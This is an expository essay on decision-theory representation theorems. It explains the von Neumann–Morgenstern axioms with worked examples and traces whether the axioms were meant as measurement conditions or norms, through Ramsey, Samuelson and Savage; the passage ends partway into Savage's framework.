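# Rationality axioms in representation theorems: descriptions of choice or norms of agency

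## What a representation theorem proves and three ways to read it

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result from their choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theory's central rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the numerical values the agent assigns to the option's possible results, each weighted by the probability of that result.

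The rule grew out of gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and Pascal proposed giving each player the average amount that player stood to win. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes two problems with using average money as a guide to choice. A lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on forever has an infinite average, because every prize adds 50 cents to it, yet most people would pay only a modest sum for a ticket. Most people would also rather have $100 for sure than an even chance of $50 or $150, and this does not seem irrational. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli addressed both problems by averaging the "utility" of money, which rises more slowly the richer a person is. But he used one formula for everyone, and it covered only money. It was still unclear how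 to find a particular person's utilities, which that person may not know by introspection, and why anyone should average utilities at all.

A representation theorem starts with an agent's ranking of options, which contains no numbers, and lists conditions on that ranking, called axioms. It proves that any ranking that meets the axioms matches the ranking produced by some numerical rule. The best-known theorem of this kind appeared in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and its numerical rule is expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that also derives the agent's probabilities from the ranking. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about whether the axioms are regularities that observers find in choices, conditions for counting as an agent, or norms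 that an agent ought to meet.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is what an agent ends up with, described as fully as the theory in question allows. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which gives a computer-checkable proof of the theorem, defines a lottery over a finite set of outcomes X as a function p that gives each outcome x a number p(x), where no number is negative and the numbers add up to 1. With three outcomes, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a lottery, and so is (1, 0, 0), which gives the first outcome for certain.

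Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that these can be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief, as long as whoever applies the theorem already has them.

Lotteries can also be mixed. The mixture αp + (1−α)q gives each outcome x the probability α·p(x) + (1−α)·q(x). It is like two draws, where the first selects lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise, and the second plays out the selected lottery. In Li's example, mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weights 0.6 and 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The theory treats the two draws as exactly as good as a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, whereas Li builds it into the definition of a mixture. An agent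 who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates it.

The last ingredient is the preference relation, the agent's ranking of options two at a time. An option is anything the agent can choose or rank; here the options are lotteries. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as". The agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≽ q but not q ≽ p. The agent is indifferent between them, written p ∼ q, when both p ≽ q and q ≽ p. As Thoma notes, theorists usually read ≽ either as the agent's disposition to choose or as the agent's judgement of which option is more worth choosing. The mathematics is the same on either reading.

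### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in the form now standard, has four axioms. They apply to all lotteries p, q and r over X.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | p ≽ q or q ≽ p |
| Transitivity | If p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r. | If p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r |
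| Continuity | If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then αp + (1−α)r ∼ q for some α between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion never changes their ranking. | p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, whenever 0 < α ≤ 1 |

The wording of the axioms varies between textbooks. Li, for example, states continuity with two mixtures of p and r, one better than q and one worse, instead of a single mixture exactly as good as q. The two versions are equivalent given the other axioms.

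The expected utility of a lottery p, for a function u that gives each outcome a real number, is

EU(p) = Σ p(x)·u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

The theorem is then this. A preference relation over the lotteries on X satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q).

The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. If u represents the agent's preferences in this way, then so does every function v = a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number, and no other function does. Mathematicians say that u is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

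Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* explains that because the theorem is an "if and only if" claim, a proof must establish both directions and then uniqueness. Computers have checked the result more than once. Li's version is written in the proof language Lean, and an earlier formalisation, *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), also treats the axioms as both necessary and sufficient.

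### A worked example

Suppose that outcome A is $100, B is $50 and C is nothing, and that an agent prefers A to B and B to C. The agent can choose either B for certain or a lottery between A and C. It chooses B when the lottery's chance of A is 60%, chooses the lottery when the chance is 80%, and is indifferent between them when the chance is 70%.

Two utilities are free for us to set, since the uniqueness clause leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open. Let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The agent is indifferent between B and the 70% lottery, so the two must have the same expected utility:

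u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This one indifference commits the agent on questions that have not yet come up. Take a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, and compare it with a lottery that has an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. Their expected utilities are

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.

The agent must therefore prefer the 40/60 lottery, even though its average payoff is $70 and the other's is $80. The utilities represent how this agent ranks gambles for money, and the agent is averse to risk.

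The same result follows without any mention of utility, and the longer route shows what the numbers stand for. Since B is exactly as good as 0.7A + 0.3C, independence allows us to put that lottery in B's place:

0.4A + 0.6B ∼ 0.4A + 0.6(0.7A + 0.3C) = 0.82A + 0.18C.

The lotteries 0.82A + 0.18C and 0.80A + 0.20C share an 80% chance of A and an 18% chance of C. They differ only in the remaining 2%, where the first gives A and the second gives C. The agent prefers A to C, so by independence the agent prefers the first lottery to the second. The agent's preference between the original pair then follows by transitivity. The figures 0.82 and 0.80 abbreviate this chain of preferences.

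Changing the unit and zero point of the utility scale does not change how the lotteries rank. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, A has 30, B has 27 and C has 20. The two lotteries then score 28.2 and 28, so the 40/60 lottery still ranks higher. Squaring the original utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, with A at 1, B at 0.49 and C at 0, but the lotteries then score 0.694 and 0.80, which reverses their ranking. Ranking lotteries by average utility therefore requires a scale that records more than the order of the outcomes.

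Schwarz compares utility with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature twice the first. Similarly, B's utility is 70% of A's on the first scale but 90% on the second, so it means nothing to call B 70% as good as A. The ratio between differences is the same on both scales, with the step from C up to B seven thirds the size of the step from B up to A.

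The numbers also can't be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that two people can have the same preferences over all lotteries even if one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad.

### Why the proof needs each axiom

The general proof extends the example to any finite number of outcomes. We rank the outcomes and pick a best one and a worst one. For each outcome x, we let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome that makes a lottery between the best and the worst exactly as good as x. We then replace each outcome in any given lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery. This produces a single lottery between the best and the worst, and its chance of the best outcome is the expected utility of the original lottery. Since a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, preference and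 expected utility rank lotteries in the same order.

Each axiom does identifiable work here, and it is easiest to see what it does by taking it away.

Without completeness, there may be no such matching chance. Suppose an agent cannot compare B with any lottery that gives A a chance between 40% and 90%. Then no single number can represent B, because any real number assigned to B would be comparable with the numbers assigned to those lotteries.

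Without transitivity an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

The continuity axiom rules out outcomes that are infinitely worse than others. Let C be death, and suppose an agent prefers A to B but prefers B to any lottery between A and C, however small the chance of C. On a scale with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(B) would have to be at least 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and therefore at least 1. But u(B) must be less than 1, because the agent prefers A to B. Many people feel at first that they are like this agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and so accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain.

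The proof relies most on independence, which allows each outcome to be replaced by its equivalent lottery and guarantees that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. The axiom has to preserve strict preferences as well as weak ones, which is why Li states separate clauses for strict preference and for indifference. An agent might prefer A for certain to every other lottery between A and C but be indifferent among the rest, so that a 99% chance of A is no better than a 1% chance. This agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and if p is at least as good as q, mixing both with the same third lottery never makes the first worse than the second. Yet no expected utility function represents these preferences, because it would have to rank the 99% lottery above the 1% lottery. Only the requirement that mixing preserve strict preferences rules this agent out.

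The converse has a short proof. Suppose that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u. Any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so the ranking satisfies the first two axioms. Expected utility changes linearly with the proportions of a mixture, so it takes every value between the expected utilities of the two lotteries being mixed, which gives continuity. Mixing p and q with the same r multiplies both expected utilities by α and adds (1−α)·EU(r) to each, so their order stays the same, which gives independence.

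### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the agent's preference ranking, not the thinking behind it. It applies to a shopper who buys from habit and has never heard of probability, provided the habits yield a ranking that obeys the axioms. This is why the phrase "as if" is common in the literature. According to an encyclopedia article also titled *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". On this view, expected utility is a standard for assessing choices, whatever procedure produced them. Thoma adds that the standard could be correct even if calculating expected utilities is a poor way to decide. If most people are bad at the calculation, they may do better with simple rules of thumb.

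The theorem also does not show that anyone should satisfy the axioms. Schwarz sets out the argument needed to get from the theorem to a norm. It has three premises: a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms; if preferences satisfy the axioms, some function u represents them; and u is the agent's true utility function. It concludes that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The theorem proves only the second premise. A defender of the norm has to argue separately that rationality requires the axioms and that the u constructed in the proof is more than one convenient way of coding the ranking.

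The equivalence does give a second way to state the norm. One can tell people to maximise expected utility or to have preferences that obey the axioms. Buchak warns that the two instructions match only if we read the first loosely, as "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". On the stricter reading, you already have a utility function and should maximise its expectation.

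Buchak illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Savage. A car buyer is willing to pay $200 more for a car that comes with a radio, but would refuse to pay $200 to have a radio fitted to the cheaper car without one. These preferences are inconsistent. The axioms alone require the buyer to change at least one of them, but either will do. If the buyer in fact wants the $200 more than the radio, though, then under the stricter instruction the mistake was being willing to pay extra for the radio when buying the car. We can apply that instruction only if we can attribute to the buyer a utility function that some of the buyer's preferences don't match.

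### Normative, descriptive and interpretive uses

Buchak distinguishes three uses of expected utility theory. In its normative use, the theory is a standard for how agents ought to choose. Thoma divides this use in two, since an agent can consult the theory before acting and an onlooker can apply it afterwards to judge whether the act was rational. In its descriptive use, found mainly in psychology and economics, the theory is a hypothesis about how people do choose. In its interpretive use, it is a way to infer what someone believes and wants from their preferences. Frank Ramsey used it this way as early as 1926.

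The uses have different implications when someone violates an axiom. Suppose the agent of the worked example, who is indifferent between B and the 70% lottery, chooses the 80/20 lottery over the 40/60 one, and that we have described the outcomes correctly. A normative theorist would conclude that the agent has made an error and should change some preference, while a descriptive theorist would conclude that the theory is wrong. If many people depart from the theory in the same predictable way, the descriptive theorist should build a better model. Buchak observes that descriptive theorists have largely given up expected utility for alternatives such as the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979).

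An interpretive theorist keeps expected utility and treats an occasional choice that doesn't fit it as a slip. Buchak gives the example of a person who usually takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but one day leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. To interpret this person, we find the coherent set of preferences closest to their actual ones and infer their beliefs and desires from it. We attribute the exception to carelessness, confusion or weakness of will, rather than to a new liking for getting wet. The interpreter stops treating the behaviour as intentional action only when no coherent set is close to the person's actual preferences.

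Evidence against the theory in one use therefore need not count against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* grants that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but says this does not settle how people should decide. Still, the uses are not fully separate. Buchak argues that interpretation depends on having the right norm, because to interpret people is to suppose that they aim, however imperfectly, at being rational. If a norm other than expected utility theory is correct, interpreters should use that one. Normative criticism also depends on interpretation, since explaining where an agent's preferences went wrong, and not just that they did, requires knowing what the agent believes and wants. And if descriptive work showed that people have no stable beliefs and desires, only responses to how a choice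 is presented, there would be little left to interpret.

### Two questions in dispute

People can agree with all of this and still disagree about what the axioms are. Much of the disagreement is about whether the axioms presuppose that an agent has ends, meaning things it wants for their own sake.

Many writers present expected utility theory as an account of instrumental rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Others present it as an account of coherence among preferences, much as logic describes consistency among beliefs regardless of their content. Buchak notes that it is far from obvious that these two ideas are the same. Some requirements look instrumental. If one act leads to a result at least as good as another's in every possible circumstance, and to a better result in some circumstance that might be actual, then an agent who does not prefer the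 first act has failed to connect means with ends. Buchak concedes that not every axiom can be defended so directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that preferences can be consistent in many ways, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends. The proof in the worked example did not depend on the agent having any reason for its ranking of $100, $50 and nothing. If the agent had no reason, and wanted none of the three for its own sake or for the sake of anything else, it is not clear what would be wrong with breaking the axioms.

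A separate dispute is over whether the axioms can purely describe choice, with no reference to what the agent thinks or feels. The status of completeness depends on the answer. If "the agent prefers p to q" means that the agent has actually chosen p over q, completeness is false of everyone, since nobody has faced more than a small fraction of the possible pairs. If it means that the agent would choose p if offered both, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness holds automatically, provided that the agent must choose something. If it means that the agent judges p to be better than q, completeness is a strong demand. The encyclopedia's example is a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty. It is questionable whether an agent should be able to rank these.

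The calibration of B relied on the agent being indifferent between $50 and a 70% chance of $100. But an observer who sees only choices will see the agent take one or the other, and Schwarz points out that an indifferent agent who picks at random may be indistinguishable from one with a preference.

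## Axioms as tools for measuring belief, utility and demand, 1926 to 1947

Preference axioms first appeared in methods of measurement. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, wanted to measure how strongly a person believes a proposition. The American economist Paul Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand without guessing at consumers' feelings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed to assign a number to what each player gets out of a game. In each case, the axioms stated what an agent's preferences or purchases had to be like for the method to work.

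### Ramsey's measurement of belief

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, a year after he died at 26. The economist John Maynard Keynes had argued that probability is a logical relation between propositions and that people can perceive this relation. Ramsey could not perceive it. He proposed to study the degrees of belief of particular people instead, so he had to explain how to measure them. He chose to measure a belief by its effect on action rather than by the strength of feeling that accompanies it, because people hold many of their firmest beliefs with hardly any feeling.

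The traditional method of measuring belief was to offer a bet and find the worst odds the person would take. Ramsey thought this basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people like or dislike betting for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion. Stakes therefore have to be in units of what the person wants. Ramsey assumed, as a rough law of psychology, that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. His theory thus takes for granted that the agent has ends, but these can be anything, including the person's own pleasure or other people's.

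Measuring beliefs by bets requires a scale of utility, but building that scale from gambles requires knowing how likely the person thinks each result is. Ramsey broke this circle with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake. Whether a coin in a stranger's pocket is lying heads up is neutral for almost everyone. Rain is not neutral for someone who may receive an umbrella or a sun hat. They will prefer getting the umbrella if it rains and the hat if it stays dry to the reverse, however likely they think rain is, so we can't infer their belief from the choice.

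The method begins by finding a neutral proposition p that the person believes to degree 1/2. Take two outcomes, α and β, that the person does not value equally. Offer a choice between "α if p is true, β if it is false" and "β if p is true, α if it is false". If the person is indifferent, the degree of belief in p is 1/2. To see why, call that degree b. Indifference means that

b·u(α) + (1−b)·u(β) = b·u(β) + (1−b)·u(α),

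which rearranges to (2b−1)·(u(α) − u(β)) = 0. Since α and β differ in value, b must be 1/2. The test works without anyone knowing how much α or β is worth.

Ramsey then uses the half-believed proposition to set a utility scale. Suppose that p is "the coin landed heads" and that a person prefers a concert to dinner, dinner to a film, and a film to staying at home. Let the concert have utility 1 and staying at home 0. If the person is indifferent between the film for certain and "concert if heads, home if tails", the film has utility 1/2. If the person is also indifferent between dinner for certain and "concert if heads, film if tails", dinner lies halfway between 1/2 and 1, at 3/4. Further halving makes the scale as fine as one likes. Ramsey's general rule is that if a person is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not", the step in utility from β up to α is the same size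 as the step from δ up to γ.

With the scale in place, bets reveal other degrees of belief. Let q be the proposition that Lake Geneva is larger than Lake Constance, and suppose the person is indifferent between dinner for certain and "concert if q, home if not". The person's degree of belief in q is then

(u(dinner) − u(home)) / (u(concert) − u(home)) = 3/4.

A person who does care whether the proposition is true can still take part, provided that the outcomes include its truth or falsity. In a bet on rain, for example, the outcomes would be a concert on a wet evening or staying at home on a dry one.

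Ramsey listed eight axioms for this procedure. Some require preferences to be ordered, for example that indifference between options be transitive. One requires that any two half-believed neutral propositions give the same results. Others require that the things needed for measurement exist, namely a half-believed neutral proposition and, for every two outcomes, another exactly halfway between them. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, reads the axioms as describing the preferences to which the measurement process applies, and calls Ramsey's representation theorem somewhat incomplete.

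### In what sense Ramsey's laws are laws of consistency

The laws of probability follow from these definitions. If a person is indifferent between α for certain and "β if q, γ if not", their degree of belief in q is (α−γ)/(β−γ), where each letter now stands for the outcome's utility. By the same definition, their degree of belief in not-q is (α−β)/(γ−β), and the two add up to 1. Ramsey derived the rule for multiplying probabilities in a similar way, from bets that are called off if some condition fails.

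Ramsey concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency, "an extension to partial beliefs of formal logic". Logic rules out believing both that it will rain and that it won't, but it doesn't determine which is true. Likewise, on Ramsey's account, a person may start with any degree of belief in rain, but someone who believes it to degree 0.6 must believe to degree 0.4 that it will stay dry. Ramsey assigned the question of which degrees of belief are good to have to a separate "logic of truth", which evaluates habits of forming beliefs by how often they lead to true ones.

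He also said that if people broke the laws, their choices would depend on the exact form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd, and a clever bettor could make sure that they lost whatever happened. Suppose someone will give up 60 units of utility for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and also 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it stays dry. If they buy both, they give up 120 and get back 100 whatever the weather.

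"Absurd" is a criticism, so Ramsey did not regard the laws as a neutral summary of how people behave. But his proof requires only that a person's preferences yield the same ratio whichever outcomes serve as stakes. If they yield 0.6 with one set of stakes and 0.4 with another, the person has no single degree of belief to measure. Ramsey's claim that such a person has made an error is separate from the proof, and he supported it with only a couple of sentences.

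### Samuelson's revealed preference

Economists had also started from psychology, though a cruder kind. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes how nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons reduced all pleasures and pains to a single dimension of utility and all desires to the desire for more of it. On that view, preferences are complete and transitive because of the way human desire works. Sugden writes that from the 1930s economists grew embarrassed by this psychology and tried to get rid of it.

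In his 1938 paper "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour", Samuelson worked from data a shopkeeper could record: the prices, the buyer's income and the bundle of goods the buyer took home. Suppose a buyer takes bundle x when a different bundle y would have cost no more. In Samuelson's later phrase, the buyer has revealed a preference for x over y. The weak axiom of revealed preference is that the same buyer never reveals a preference for y over x. So whenever the buyer takes y, x must cost more than y.

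The following two purchases break the axiom. There are two goods, and (1, 4) means one unit of the first and four of the second. The buyer has an income of 9 each time.

| Prices | Cost of (1, 4) | Cost of (4, 1) | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 + 8 = 9 | 4 + 2 = 6 | (1, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 8 + 1 = 9 | (4, 1) |

Each time, the buyer could have afforded the other bundle and had 3 left over. Samuelson ruled out by assumption the possibility that the buyer is simply indifferent between the two bundles. As Sugden notes, he made it an axiom that buyers strictly prefer whatever they choose to everything else they could have had, which works only because his theory covers only consumers facing market prices. In this example, it is enough to assume that more of a good is always better. At the first prices the buyer could also have had (7, 1), which costs 9. By this assumption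 (7, 1) is better than (4, 1), and the buyer chose (1, 4) over (7, 1), so (1, 4) must be strictly better than (4, 1). At the second prices, the same reasoning with the bundle (1, 7) gives the opposite conclusion. But "more is always better" is an assumption about what the buyer wants, and it can't be observed in the two purchases.

The violation might be a mistake. If the buyer had bought (4, 1) at the first prices and (1, 4) at the second, the same goods would have cost 12 instead of 18. A buyer who wanted both bundles and did not mind which came first spent 6 more than necessary.

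It might also be a change of taste. Suppose the first good is lemonade and the second is soup, and the first purchase was in January and the second in July. Soup is expensive in January because everyone wants it, including this buyer. The buyer got the preferred good both times and wasted nothing.

The shopkeeper's record is identical in both stories. It does show that a prediction failed, since an economist who assumed fixed tastes would have said after the first purchase that the buyer would never choose (4, 1) when (1, 4) was affordable. Calling the purchases a mistake requires a further claim about the buyer's aims. Amartya Sen later turned this point into a general objection to consistency conditions on choice.

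Sugden describes a positivist view, common among economists, on which "consistent" means only that some theory predicts the choices. The buyer in the table takes four units of the more expensive good and one of the cheaper both times, and a theory on which people do this would have predicted both purchases. By this standard, the purchases are inconsistent only with a theory that gives the buyer a fixed ranking of bundles.

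The weak axiom doesn't guarantee such a ranking either. In one example, a buyer with an income of 8 chooses among bundles of three goods, X = (1, 2, 2), Y = (2, 1, 2) and Z = (2, 2, 1).

| Prices | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 9 | 8 | X |
| (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 8 | 9 | Y |
| (1, 2, 2) | 9 | 8 | 8 | Z |

The buyer has revealed a preference for X over Z, for Z over Y and for Y over X. These purchases satisfy the weak axiom because the buyer never reveals opposite preferences between the same two bundles, but no utility function can rank X above Z, Z above Y and Y above X. In 1950, the economist Hendrik Houthakker published a stronger axiom that forbids such cycles. Before then, economists who wanted to derive a complete and transitive ranking from purchases alone had to assume more than Samuelson had in 1938.

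### What von Neumann and Morgenstern said they were doing

Writers disagree about the purpose of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, holds that the two did not see their axioms as norms that people ought to follow, and that the normative interpretations came later. Buchak instead presents their theorem as a step in the history of normative theory, because it let people apply the rule "maximise expected utility" without knowing their utilities by introspection.

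The book gives some support to each. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern say that they are not doing empirical research and will draw only on "commonplace experience" of human behaviour. They want to find the principles that "define 'rational behavior'" in a social economy. They first describe the solution to a game as a set of rules for how each participant is to behave in every situation that could arise. The rules have to allow for other players who act irrationally, because otherwise nobody could show that rational behaviour is superior to any other kind. These aims are hard to reconcile with the claim that their theory was purely predictive.

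But those passages concern how to play a game once the players' utilities are known. The axioms serve an earlier and smaller purpose. In a few pages of the first chapter, von Neumann and Morgenstern use them to defend numerical utility against economists who thought that only the order of a person's preferences had any meaning. Most of the book assumes that everyone's aim is money, and they call their attitude to the measurement of utility "mainly opportunistic". They left the proof that the axioms yield a numerical utility for an appendix to the second edition of 1947.

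Von Neumann and Morgenstern modelled their measurement of utility on the theory of heat. People could at first say only that one body felt warmer than another, and physicists later built a numerical scale. The scale for utility starts from an "immediate sensation of preference" and adds probability. Suppose that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is stronger, we offer the person either coffee for certain or a glass that is equally likely to contain tea or milk. Choosing the coffee indicates that the preference for coffee over milk is stronger than the preference for tea over coffee. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say that an observer could obtain such answers reproducibly by "questioning". They were measuring a state of mind through what people report, whereas Samuelson had tried to do without states of mind.

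Von Neumann and Morgenstern defend measuring utility against an objection some economists might raise, that ordinary people never measure their utilities and act with only a vague sense of them. They reply that people deal with light and heat just as vaguely, but physicists still had to measure both. They add that people later came to use those measurements in everyday life, and that the same might one day happen with utility.

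Their comments on the individual axioms fit this purpose. They write that whether a person can always rank two alternatives is "a question of fact", and they concede that it may be more realistic to assume people sometimes can't. A mathematical theory would still be possible in that case, with several numbers for each alternative instead of one. They call transitivity "plausible and generally accepted" and continuity "plausible". They never call a person who violates an axiom irrational in this commentary.

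They also raise an objection to their own theory. A person may enjoy or dislike the act of gambling, and a theory that averages utilities seems to leave this out. They answer that they have practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", so one cannot state the idea of a separate utility of gambling within the axioms without contradiction. They leave open the possibility that a more refined psychology could handle it.

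The comparison with heat doesn't extend to how the axioms are judged. A physicist would test an assumption about heat by experiment, but von Neumann and Morgenstern want each axiom to have "an immediate intuitive meaning by which its appropriateness may be judged directly". They ask the reader to judge the axioms by reflection, but don't say whether to reflect on how people do choose or on how a sensible person would.

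### The independence axiom that nobody had written down

The book's axioms do not include independence, the condition on which the standard proof relies most. The closest is a rule that if v is better than u, any mixture of the two is better than u and worse than v. This rule compares a mixture only with u and v themselves, whereas independence concerns how two lotteries compare after we mix each with the same third lottery.

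Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain why the independence condition does not appear explicitly among von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In modern versions of the theorem, the symbols stand for lotteries. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, u and v stand for "utilities", which are not yet numbers. Each is best understood as an indifference class, a set of all the lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then write αu + (1−α)v, as though two classes could be mixed in the same way as two lotteries.

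That expression has a meaning only if it does not matter which member of each class goes into the mixture. The agent from the worked example in the previous section is indifferent between $50 for certain and a 70% chance of $100, so both belong to the same class, u. Let v be the class that contains getting nothing. To find ½u + ½v, we can mix the $50 with nothing, which gives a 50% chance of $50, or mix the 70% lottery with nothing, which gives a 35% chance of $100. If the agent prefers the 35% chance of $100, then ½u + ½v refers to two different classes, and we cannot check the axioms because the notation is not well defined.

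The notation therefore works only for agents who satisfy this condition:

if P ∼ P′, then αP + (1−α)Q ∼ αP′ + (1−α)Q.

This is a version of independence. Given suitable ordering and continuity conditions, it is equivalent to the versions that use preference instead of indifference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the step by writing that they had assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities, and that "therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". They likened this to adding masses. Fishburn and Wakker point out that adding masses also depends on a condition, that the total stays the same when one object is replaced by another of equal mass. Physicists have established that this condition holds, but nobody had established the matching condition for preferences, and later research has found that many people's preferences violate it.

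The book contains the beginnings of an argument that one alternative in a lottery should not affect the value of another, because the agent will get only one of them. The alternatives therefore cannot complement each other as a left shoe complements a right one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use this reasoning to justify the weaker axioms about mixtures that they did include.

Fishburn and Wakker stress that the mathematics is correct, but they consider indifference classes an unfortunate starting point because an agent actually faces lotteries. Norman Dalkey identified how independence had entered the theory, but his 1949 paper went largely unnoticed. The economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their 1953 third edition that their discussion of "natural operations" had covered what mattered in the axiom, but they still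 did not add it to their list of axioms.

### The case for measurement without norms in 1947

In 1947 there was a strong case that the axioms had no normative content. A thermometer needs a liquid that expands steadily as it warms. Water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, so a water thermometer could show the same level at two different temperatures. This makes water unsuitable for thermometers, but nobody would say that water ought to behave differently. Similarly, no utility scale fits a person whose preferences run in a circle. This is a limit of the method, and any reason to fault the person would have to come from elsewhere.

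Ramsey's proof needs an outcome halfway in value between every two outcomes just as much as it needs transitivity. No one has a duty to supply such outcomes, so an axiom cannot be a norm merely because a theorem depends on it.

The definition of utility supports the same conclusion, because if utility is whatever makes the expectation formula work, "maximise expected utility" gives very little advice. People who satisfy the axioms already do it, and people who violate them have no such utility function to maximise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could still use utilities to advise players on strategy without holding that players ought to have them, just as an engineer can use temperature readings to give advice without holding that materials ought to have temperatures.

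Ramsey's bettor is the obvious difficulty for the measurement reading, because a guaranteed loss looks like a fault in the bettor's own choices. A defender of that reading can answer that the loss is bad only for someone who wants to keep what is lost, so the criticism depends on that person's ends and not on the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark about mutually exclusive alternatives is harder to reconcile with the measurement reading. They argued that the prize an agent will not get is irrelevant, which is a reason for the agent to ignore it, but they offered no observations to show that people do ignore it.

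## The axioms become norms and people are asked whether they accept them (from 1948)

In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman used expected utility to explain why many people pay both to avoid risk, by buying insurance, and to take it on, by buying lottery tickets. They suggested that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last over some ranges of wealth and more over others, so that both purchases could maximise the same person's expected utility. This was a hypothesis about what people do, but by the time his own book appeared in 1954, Savage valued expected utility theory mainly as a standard for what to do.

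In the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with almost all of his ideas about utility. The exception is the normative interpretation, which he thought they did not explicitly support and might not want attributed to them.

Others had reached this interpretation before him. In 1950 Jacob Marschak, an economist at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, wrote that a decision may obey all the rules of logic and arithmetic and still be inadvisable. He wanted further rules that would "prolong" logic and arithmetic "into the realm of decision", and he defined rational behaviour as following them. His rules were essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

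Samuelson took longer to persuade. He disliked Friedman and Savage's account of gambling and, according to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), remarked that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about it as Pascal. Between May and September 1950 he argued about the theory by letter with Savage, Friedman and Marschak. *How economists came to accept expected utility theory* (Moscati 2016) uses these letters to reconstruct how Samuelson came to accept the theory and how Savage revised his reasons for supporting it. According to Małecka, Samuelson came to find the independence axiom compelling as a norm, and Savage began to defend the theory with principles that can guide a person's decisions. Samuelson also fits the description in Savage's book of an unnamed "serious critic" who found von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms gratuitous until he learned that parts of them follow from the sure-thing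 principle.

Samuelson still did not think that the theory described how people behave. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, quotes him telling a conference in 1952 that it was "rather insignificant" as an explanation of real behaviour.

### Savage's states, acts and outcomes

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are known, but in most decisions they are not. Savage therefore began with states, which are descriptions of the world that omit nothing relevant to the decision. An event is a set of states, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Outcomes, which Savage calls "consequences", can include anything a person might care about, such as money, health, the well-being of others or the will of God.

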